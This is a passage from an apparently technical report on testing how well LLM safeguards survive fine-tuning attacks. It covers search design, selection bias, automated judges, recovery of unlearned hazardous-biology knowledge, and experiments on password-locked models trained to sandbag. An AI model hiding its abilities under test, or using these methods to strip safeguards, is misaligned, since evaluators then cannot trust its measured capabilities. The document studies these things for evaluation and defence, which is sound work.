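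Hossain and colleagues shortened the search by finding the best weakened attack on the undefended model and holding it fixed while they tuned the defence. Tuning this way takes 30 attack runs, whereas a new 40-trial search against each of the 30 defended models would take 1,200. But a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fit that attack too closely, as TAR's repair did when its developers trained it against a known list of attacks. A reasonable compromise is to tune the defence against a fixed attack, then run a full search against only the best defended model, for a total of 70 attack runs.

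The defence's score in such a search should include the model's general ability. The stated objective was harmfulness after the attack, which a defence can lower simply by ruining that ability.

Like repeating the defence training on new seeds, this tuning matters for claims about a method, but a developer testing one finished set of weights can skip it.

### How a search misleads

A search with too few trials can miss a successful attack. If 5 per cent of the configurations in the search space remove the safeguard, ten random trials have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In the other 60 per cent of searches, TPE begins its modelling without a single success and may settle on a mediocre region and refine it. Evaluators can plot the best score so far against the number of trials. If the curve is still rising at trial 40, the search ended too early. A flat curve is reassuring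 only if a second search from new random trials reaches the same result.

Giving every model the same number of trials seems fair but favours the defences. Zloczower and colleagues found that the effect of an attack depends on the model, the defence and the learning rate together, and a defence often narrows the range of settings that work. Suppose that 20 per cent of configurations succeed on the undefended model and 2 per cent on the defended one. Forty random trials will almost certainly break the first model, but they have a 45 per cent chance of missing every successful attack on the second:

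$$0.98^{40}\approx0.45.$$

The results would then show a large benefit from a defence that an attacker could break by trying more configurations. Evaluators should keep trying new configurations on the models that seem to resist, and report how many trials each model received.

Glarou and Jaggi check that the best learning rate doesn't lie at the edge of the range they searched. The same check applies to the number of steps and the LoRA rank. Hossain and colleagues raised their longest run from 512 to 1,024 steps because some models learned slowly at the chosen learning rate. If 1,024 steps works best, the search needs to include an even longer run.

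### Why the winning score is too high

The errors described so far make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Choosing the highest of 40 noisy scores, or the most harmful checkpoint, makes it look weaker than it is.

Suppose that 40 configurations all have a true harmfulness of 0.60, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Errors of this size are plausible, since *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports spreads of up to 8.7 percentage points around its attack success rates. The largest of 40 independent normal errors is on average 2.16 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will score about

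$$0.60+2.16\times0.05\approx0.71.$$

Nothing in the search is better than 0.60, yet the report would say 0.71.

In a real search the configurations differ, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let the true scores have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the errors a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normal, then on average

$$\text{winning score}=\mu+2.16\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{excess due to luck}=2.16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

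With $\mu=0.50$, $\tau=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the winner scores 0.74 on average, but its true harmfulness is 0.69. The excess grows as the configurations become more alike, as they do late in a TPE search, when most trials cluster around the best-scoring configuration so far. A trial that scores well by luck can also steer the search, because it enters the better group and TPE then samples later trials near it.

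Hossain and colleagues report the winning trials' own scores, so their figures probably include some of this excess. An error of 0.05 or 0.10 wouldn't overturn the finding that all 21 models can be made harmful, but it could easily reverse the order of two models that differ by 0.02. In the earlier version, the highest scores were 0.87 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers doubted that such differences were significant.

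An attack can also pass the ability limit by chance. Suppose an attack truly lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy from 44 to 32 per cent, and the limit is 34 per cent. On 140 questions, a score of 32 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so the attack has roughly a 30 per cent chance of passing. Among 40 trials, several may pass this way.

Splitting the prompts is again part of the remedy, but the winner of a search also needs fresh training runs:

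1. Before the search, divide the prompts into two sets. StrongREJECT's 313 could make 150 for the search and 163 for the report. Do the same with the ability questions.
2. After the search, take the three best configurations, since the true best may not have come first.
3. Run each of them with five new seeds and score every resulting model on the prompts held back.
4. Report all 15 scores, along with the original winning score and the number of trials.

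This adds 15 runs to a search of 40. If the winning configuration's score drops from 0.74 to 0.69, the difference is ordinary selection bias. If it drops to 0.30, the configuration works only occasionally.

That occasional success may still matter, because a lucky order of training examples can produce a model that really is more harmful, and an attacker can keep that model. A winning score can also come from luck in the scoring, which disappears when the same weights are tested on new prompts. Evaluators should therefore save the winning weights and score them on the held-back prompts as well. That score measures what the attacker gained from this search, while the runs with new seeds show how easily someone else could get the same result.

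### Searching at 8B and at 70B

In the earlier version of TamperBench, a full 40-trial search took about as much computation as one embedding attack, roughly three hours on an A100 (a data-centre GPU), or under five minutes per trial. In the KDD version, which trains on more data for longer, an embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much computation as one fine-tuning run. If an embedding attack still takes three hours, a fine-tuning run takes about 24 minutes and a 40-trial search about 16 hours.

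Training a model and having it answer questions both take computation roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so a trial with a 70-billion-weight model should take almost nine times as much as one with an eight-billion-weight model. The table applies this scaling to both versions. It also gives the memory needed, assuming two bytes per weight to store the model and about 16 for full-parameter training with AdamW. All the figures are estimates, and splitting a large model across GPUs adds overhead.

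| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 short trials with 64 examples | 2 A100-hours | 20 A100-hours |
| 40 trials with 1,350 examples | 16 A100-hours | 140 A100-hours |
| The same for all eight fine-tuning attacks | 130 A100-hours | 1,100 A100-hours |
| Memory to store the weights | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Memory for full-parameter training | 130 GB | 1,100 GB |

An eight-GPU machine could finish the whole set of configurations for a 70B model in about six days, which is practical for any organisation that can train such a model. Memory is a tighter constraint than time, because full-parameter training at 70B doesn't fit on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Evaluators using a single machine would need LoRA or other memory-saving methods.

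The compute needed for a search can depend more on the length of each attack than on the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took about 34 GPU-hours each on a model with 6.9 billion weights. Forty trials of that length would take about 1,360 GPU-hours, more than the estimate for all eight shorter attacks on a model with 70 billion weights.

Evaluators with a small budget can search on a smaller model from the same family first, fix the settings that made little difference there, such as the chat template, and use the large model's trials to vary the learning rate, warmup and number of steps. Stopping weak trials early also saves computation, but runs look weak during warmup even if they would later succeed. Hossain and colleagues broke the 70B Llama model, which had no special defence, with 30 LoRA trials. If a defended model of that size survived 30 trials, evaluators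 would have to extend the search before treating this as evidence of durability.

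## Measuring the model after the attack

When scoring a model after an attack, evaluators can miss a dangerous ability that the attack restored, or rate the model as dangerous when the attack has ruined it. They can catch many of these errors by reading a sample of the model's answers.

### Answers in the wrong format

The usual way to score WMDP-Bio is to give the model a question with its four options, followed by "Answer:", and compare the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. Unlearning papers such as *GROM* (2026) and *EvoMU* (2026) still measure forgetting by the most probable option. The method is quick, but it records an answer even for a model that would never have written a letter at that point.

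Qi and colleagues tested the first version of the biology model that TAR's developers released. Before any fine-tuning, it scored 24 per cent on multiple-choice questions, about the level of guessing. They then put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template and let the model write freely. Either GPT-4o or human readers worked out which option it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45 per cent with both, so the model had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to lack, and a different prompt was enough to reveal it.

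Part of the explanation is that, inside a chat template, the model tends to begin with a sentence, so the answer letter comes later or not at all. The ranking of the four letters at the first position is therefore a poor guide to what the model would say. The table shows accuracy measured by letter ranking, with and without the template and a start-of-text marker, a special token that can precede the prompt.

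| Model | Plain prompt | Template | Marker | Template and marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended reference | 71.1 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| TAR, first version | 24.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| TAR, second version | 28.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

When the marker was present, adding the template lowered the undefended model's score by 23 points, although its capabilities had not changed. The marker alone raised the first TAR model's score by 16 points, which the position of the letter can't explain. That model's safeguard probably depended in part on the exact form of the prompt.

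TAR's developers later found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. They removed the biology text for the second version, and Qi and colleagues did not raise that version's score with any format they tried.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found less reason to worry about format. They compared the letter ranking with the letter that the model actually wrote, across eight unlearning methods, and the two accuracies were strongly correlated. RMU still shows how an overall figure can mislead. Only 40 per cent of the RMU model's answers were a bare letter, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave every other answer the 25 per cent credit of a guess, so the total came to about

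$$0.4\times40+0.6\times25=31\text{ per cent}.$$

The ELM model had a similar total, and 90 per cent of its answers were in the right format. The test of written answers also accepted only a single letter as the next token, so it would have missed a correct answer inside a sentence. Qi and colleagues found many of TAR's correct answers inside sentences.

A multiple-choice test with no option to decline can also hide a refusal. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP-Bio, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4 per cent of the time, the RMU model 62.5 per cent, and a model treated with another unlearning method, NPO, 94.2 per cent. With only the four original options, such models' answers can look like guesses. A model may choose the apology because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned to decline, and further training might quickly undo that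 learned habit.

Format matters even more when evaluators compare scores before and after an attack. If the attack data consist of questions followed by a letter, the model may gain points just by learning to answer with a letter. Before the attack, evaluators should score the released model in several formats, including free text, and later compare its best result with the attacked model's best. They should choose the best formats using one set of questions and report accuracy on another.

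### Models the attack has broken

When Hossain and colleagues set their search to maximise only the StrongREJECT score, it selected a full-parameter attack on Qwen3-8B that cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, not far above guessing. The model still scored as harmful because StrongREJECT doesn't test whether the instructions in a reply would work.

The utility constraint in their main results rules out such attacks. It allows a relative drop of 10 per cent, so Qwen3-8B would have to keep about 53 per cent accuracy. Loosening the limit to 20 per cent lowers that threshold to about 47 per cent. It also raised the harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so a tight limit can exclude attacks that a real attacker would prefer.

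Someone who wants help with one dangerous task may not care if the model gets worse at law or history, and can use an unmodified model for everything else. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may not always need to preserve general ability, but defend the limit as a practical check against overfitting to the harmfulness score. The attacker does need the abilities the task requires, but MMLU-Pro may be a poor measure of them. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in MMLU-Pro scores were uncorrelated with changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills such as designing protocols. MMLU-Pro was a better guide to broad damage. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10 per cent, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

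One multiple-choice test can miss a collapse in a model's other abilities. Qi and colleagues found that the second TAR model scored 55.0 per cent on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, compared with 65.7 for the undefended model, a drop that a 20 per cent limit would allow. But its accuracy fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent on school mathematics and from 54.7 to 21.1 on programming, because it often wrote nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", so its low WMDP-Bio score in every format may partly reflect general damage to its ability in biology.

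These ability scores also depended on the prompt. Adding the start-of-text marker reduced the second TAR model's programming score to zero but raised its conversation score from 2.3 to 5.3 out of 10. Qi and colleagues report the better of the two scores for each ability test. This is also sensible for a utility constraint, since an attacker would use whichever prompt works.

The limit matters most in tests of refusal, because a broken model can score highly on them. For these tests, evaluators should report the highest harmfulness score under limits of 10 and 20 per cent and with no limit. They should also report results from a test of the skills the attacker would need. If an attack succeeds only without a limit, evaluators should read the model's replies before concluding that the safeguard can be removed.

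### Suppressed or absent knowledge

A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that something stops it from using that knowledge. Qi and colleagues propose telling these apart by training the model on harmless data that don't contain the knowledge. This training shouldn't restore knowledge that a safeguard has removed, so if the ability returns, the model had probably kept the knowledge.

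For TAR, they fine-tuned the second model on the retain set, a collection of texts on knowledge that the defence was supposed to leave intact. They trained for 1,000 steps, with the same 100-step warmup and cosine decay that had worked on hazardous text. This restored much of the lost WMDP-Bio accuracy, with both the original code and their own.

A test of RepNoise used two sets of 100 harmless fine-tuning examples. One set taught the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant but contained no malicious requests. The other was selected from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, using a method for finding harmless examples that weaken safety. Training passed through each set 25 times in batches of 64, or about 50 updates per set. Afterwards, the model again answered many of the harmful questions it had refused or failed to answer before.

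The TAR result is better evidence about knowledge than a harmfulness score is, because WMDP-Bio tests particular facts. A harmfulness score can rise when a model merely becomes more willing to answer. In the persona test, the prompt also told the model to obey, which may have contributed to the result.

The filtered Deep Ignorance models are a useful control. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores flat. We would expect this result if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

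O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology papers, which shouldn't teach correct facts, and scores on the biology questions often went up. They suspect that the papers familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions. A higher score after harmless training therefore doesn't always mean that a model has regained old knowledge. Some of TAR's recovery could have the same cause, and repeating the test with questions that are harder to guess would show how much.

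A lack of recovery is even weaker evidence, because the harmless training may have been too short, or its learning rate too low, to disturb the safeguard. For comparison, evaluators should also run the test on a model known to have suppressed knowledge and on one that never learned the subject.

### Multiple-choice shortcuts

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. If an attack taught a model scoring at chance only this habit, its score would rise by 21 points without the model learning any biology.

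To find the questions most open to guessing, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. They then dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868 of the original 1,273. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions ($0.25^3\times1{,}273$).

This "robust" subset still allows some shortcuts. One of the three models had picked the right answer to 54.67 per cent of all the questions, or about 696, without seeing the questions themselves. Removing the 405 leaves it with about 291 correct out of 868, or 34 per cent.

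O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version, known as a cloze test, with 1,076 questions. The model never sees the options side by side. The program instead measures how well the model predicts the text of each answer $a$ after the question $q$, and picks the one with the lowest perplexity:

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\Big).$$

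Dividing by the answer's length $|a|$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The cloze test leaves out questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

| Model, before any attack | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |

The filtered model's score on the multiple-choice subset, about ten points above chance, may come entirely from shortcuts rather than knowledge of hazardous biology. The model that saw only the options would score about as well, and the filtered model scores at chance on the cloze test.

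An attack can also appear to work on one version but not the other. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the activations of their filtered models instead of the weights, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. They suggest that the attack raised scores through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The cloze test is harder even for a model that knows the material. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, so a partial recovery would be hard to measure. Evaluators should use both the cloze and multiple-choice versions, and treat a gain that appears only in multiple choice as possible test-taking skill.

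### How far to trust an automated judge

Free-text replies need a judge, usually another language model. The StrongREJECT grader's scores match human ratings well on replies to jailbreak prompts, but a damaged model can produce text unlike any used to train or check the judge.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, judged the replies. After training on school science questions with one-letter answers, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness rate rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. When the model was instead trained on mathematics problems with written solutions, the rate was 7.0 per cent. Models trained on the science questions often answered unsafe questions with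 a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

An attack that trains on WMDP-style questions could cause the same problem if evaluators then tested the model for refusals. A short calculation shows how large the error can be. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

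$$q=sp+f(1-p).$$

With $p=0.2$, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the judge reports 26 per cent. If fine-tuning makes the replies incoherent and $f$ rises to 0.4, the judge reports 50 per cent, although the model is no more harmful than before. Evaluators who label a random sample of replies by hand can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for $p$:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

They need a separate sample from each attacked model, since the judge's error rates can change with the text.

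Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the replies, which they measured with GPT-2, an older language model. High perplexity can mean the text is incoherent. But a model that repeats one phrase forever can have low perplexity, because repetition is easy to predict, so evaluators still need to read some replies.

Judges can disagree about fluent text as well. Hossain and colleagues' second judge gave the model defended with CRL a slightly lower average harmfulness score than the undefended model, but their main judge, GPT-4o mini, gave both 0.85.

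Two judges sometimes measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which measures harmfulness, with a judge that scores only whether the model complied. On models trained to follow ordinary instructions, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to an unsafe question with safe information. For the smallest Llama model, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell.

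Results also depend on the choice of prompts. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Hossain and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely changes in StrongREJECT scores tracked changes in three other harmfulness benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put all the results in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The last column gives the chance that both tests would agree on which of two randomly chosen attacks raised harmfulness more, calculated here by assuming that the changes are normally distributed.

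| Benchmark compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 | 76% |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 | 74% |
| Policy-Eval | 0.54 | 69% |

Two benchmarks would therefore disagree on about a quarter to a third of such comparisons. This disagreement matters little when an attack raises harmfulness from 0.1 to 0.8, but it makes rankings of similar defences unreliable.

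Reporting the components of a score helps readers see why models score differently. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often (12 and 10 per cent of the time), but the smaller model's replies were less specific and less convincing, so it looked more resistant only because it was less capable.

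### What the scores leave open

Even an accurate score is only a proxy for harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, while real biological misuse may also require skills such as interpreting images and using tools. StrongREJECT rates how useful a reply appears, and a judge without subject expertise can't tell a procedure that works from one that only looks plausible.

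Low scores also have limits, because a model that has never learned a fact can still help someone who supplies the source material. The filtered Deep Ignorance models, for example, did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where the model could combine many sources and explain them to a novice.

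The choice of attack data can also produce a low score. *SHRED* (2026) tested the assumption that the official WMDP training texts contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions. For 92.9 per cent of the biology questions, at least one keyword from the correct answer appeared in the texts, but many matches were coincidental, and a substantial share of WMDP questions depended on knowledge that wasn't in the texts. An attack that uses only these texts may fail to raise the score because they don't contain the answers. Before treating such a failure as evidence of a strong safeguard, evaluators should check whether the same texts raise the score of a model that never learned the subject.

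## Checking the test on models with known hidden abilities

When an attack raises a model's WMDP-Bio score to 45 per cent, evaluators usually can't tell whether a better attack would have reached 46 or 70, because nobody knows the highest score the model can reach.

Researchers get round this by building models that hide an ability of known size. They train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to recover the ability without using the password. If the model scores $s_{\text{locked}}$ without the password, $s_{\text{open}}$ with it and $s_{\text{attack}}$ after the attack, the recovered share is

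$$R=\frac{s_{\text{attack}}-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{open}}-s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 20 per cent without the password, 60 per cent with it and 50 per cent after an attack, the attack has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points. The recovered share is 75 per cent, so the attack has missed a quarter of an ability that the model certainly has.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models with about seven billion weights to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has one billion weights. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

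Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked models on correct answers. On the three tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Training on a single demonstration still took 256, 512 or 1,024 passes. An evaluator who made only three might have found nothing. The learning rate mattered too, so Greenblatt and colleagues used $1.5\times10^{-6}$ for the written tasks and a tenth of that for MMLU. They chose the number of passes using the test score, so their results probably slightly overstate how well the attack works.

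The quality of the demonstrations limited recovery more than their number did. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password, regardless of the number of answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a real safety test, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

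They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model so rarely produced a correct answer that there was little to reward.

### Harder locks and other ways to open them

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several recovery methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using password-locked models and circuit-broken models, whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how to build a circuit-broken model. The developer trains a password-locked model further, so that its internal activations as well as its answers change when the password is absent.

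*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover hidden abilities with prompting and fine-tuning, but not with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. In programming, only fine-tuning worked.

Le and colleagues overturned part of this verdict by changing the edit. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, they replaced $h$ with

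$$h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t^{*}v,$$

where $t^{*}$ is the value along $v$ when the model answers honestly. Steering pushes the activation by a fixed amount, whereas this edit sets it to the honest value. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning. The same edit along a random direction recovered almost nothing, so the gain didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

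The edit recovered 99, 94 and 44 per cent on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it failed to restore coherent answers on a circuit-broken model. A recovery method can therefore fail because of how someone applied it, and success on one kind of lock doesn't guarantee success on another. Evaluators should test their attack on more than one kind.

### A blind test with honest models

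In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, removed this advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group built five models, and another had to find out which were sandbagging, meaning hiding an ability during a test.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The other three models did not hide abilities.

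Without training the models, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. They misjudged Cedar, writing that it was the only one fit for deployment. They then fine-tuned models for many passes on a single worked solution for each test, written by the stronger Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose above its password scores on every test they tried, and the testers identified it correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, and training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

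The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the recovered share was $35/13$, or about 270 per cent. Unlocking can't account for all of that. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about the exercises, or the password may not have brought out everything Oak could do. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on the same demonstration would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, it is safer to treat a password score as the minimum of a model's ability than as the maximum.

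Honest models improved too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on hard science questions, so the testers kept wrongly suspecting it. The ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. By the end, the testers had classified only two of the five models correctly.

These gains matter less in a capability estimate, since an attacker benefits either way. But some gains reflect no useful ability. After training on one game of noughts and crosses, most models won or drew nearly every game because their computer opponent always made the same moves, so they could copy the demonstration.

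Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover their hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests generally fell too, and later attempts with other settings did no better. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training data much closer to the test. An evaluator who removes refusals and then sees a low score therefore can't assume the model has shown all it can do.

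### When good demonstrations are scarce

A single correct demonstration is easy to get for a school mathematics problem, but may not exist for a task that few people can do. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied this case with models trained to underperform in mathematics, science and programming. The evaluators had only weaker models to write demonstrations and judge answers, along with ten verified examples. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...*

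| Training | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | None in nearly all runs |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, with Llama 3.1-8B | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone often taught the model to write convincing wrong answers, which the weaker model rewarded. An evaluator who watched only the reward would have thought the attack was working. Fine-tuning the model beforehand made it try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

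Recovery was much lower when the model could distinguish training from later use. With the weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88 to 36 per cent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent in science. Evaluators should therefore keep the prompt format and system instructions the same in training and testing, and check the final score against verified answers.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

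A higher score after fine-tuning can come from an ability the model already had or from one it has just learned, and the type of training doesn't show which. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour that was already available.

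Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that an attacker with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information.

One control is to train on unrelated demonstrations. After training on a single science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 at noughts and crosses. A science question can't teach either skill, so Cedar must already have had them. But when Oak trained on reasoning or programming problems, its hacking score didn't rise, although it was hiding some hacking ability. A gain from unrelated training is therefore good evidence of an existing ability, but a model that doesn't improve may still be hiding one.

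However, a gain from unrelated training can't show that an ability was deliberately hidden. The ordinary eight-billion-weight Llama gained as much on the reasoning problems from a programming demonstration as from a reasoning one. Greenblatt and colleagues even raised locked models' scores slightly on two of their four tasks by training them on a few of the weak model's poor answers.

A model that never had the ability is also a useful control. If the same training raises the locked model's score by 40 points and the control's by 10, learning the ability from scratch is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The control should closely resemble the locked model, because a larger or more capable model may learn faster.

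How fast the score rises is also informative, and Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Let $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ be the model's loss on the $i$th training answer just before it trains on that answer. If $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new questions, the excess description length over $n$ examples is

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

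Excess description length measures how much information from the training answers the model has absorbed and can apply to new questions. Suppose that two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model drops to 0.5 bits after five examples, so its excess description length is $5\times1.5=7.5$ bits. The second improves at a constant rate over all 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about $1{,}000\times0.75=750$ bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

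The measure depends on the attack configuration. If a low learning rate delayed the first model's drop until example 200, its value would be 300 bits, and the ability would look newly taught. Evaluators should tune the learning rate first and compare only values from the same configuration. They should also score only the part of the output that contains the answer, because learning the answer format can cause a rapid early gain. They can check the measure by training on random labels, which should give a value near zero.

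*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests limiting how many parameters the attack can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, about two lines of text, so a large gain from training them is hard to explain as new knowledge.

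### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators can use models with hidden abilities to check whether an attack recovers an ability they know is there. They also want to know whether a strong fine-tuning attack recovers as much as attacks they haven't thought of would. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They compared fine-tuning with five kinds of prompt attack, which stood in for unforeseen ones.

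The better of a LoRA and a full-parameter fine-tuning attack raised WMDP-Bio accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. A harder comparison used prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve. Le and colleagues call such estimates upper bounds, which is too strong given the five exceptions. The 65 models also have limited variety, because 64 are checkpoints from only eight unlearning runs and all come from the same original model.

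An attack can help predict how well prompt attacks will work without setting a limit on their success. Harmless fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes some of the weights, were weaker attacks, but their success correlated with that of both sets of prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used a regression to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model, adding results from attacks on the weights or activations raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The variance explained rose from about 59 to 69 per cent, a useful gain that still left almost a third unexplained.

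These results cover unseen prompts but not unseen fine-tuning methods. Harmful fine-tuning attacks differed considerably even from one another, so withstanding one attack is weak evidence that a model will withstand another. In a smaller experiment on refusals in nine models, fine-tuning again tended to be stronger than prompting, but the sample was too small to establish a reliable correlation.

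### Whether artificial hiding is too easy to undo

A model that learned to hide an ability through a short fine-tuning run may reveal it after another short run. If hidden abilities that arise naturally are harder to recover, success on such models will make an attack look more effective than it is.

Some direct evidence supports this objection. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task and built the lock into some of them from the start of training. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the task first and received the lock later. They all unlocked eventually, though, and the number of demonstrations needed was still small.

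*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that most earlier designs, including password-locked models, revealed their hidden abilities even after training on unrelated data. Success on such a model may have more to do with how poorly the ability was hidden than with how strong the attack was. A model that hides an ability better is a useful test only if it still has the ability, because otherwise a failed attack is no evidence against the method. Finke and colleagues checked that their own model still had the ability by looking for the correct answer in its private reasoning while it withheld that answer from the user. The model resisted prompting and was more robust to training than most earlier designs, though not fully resistant.

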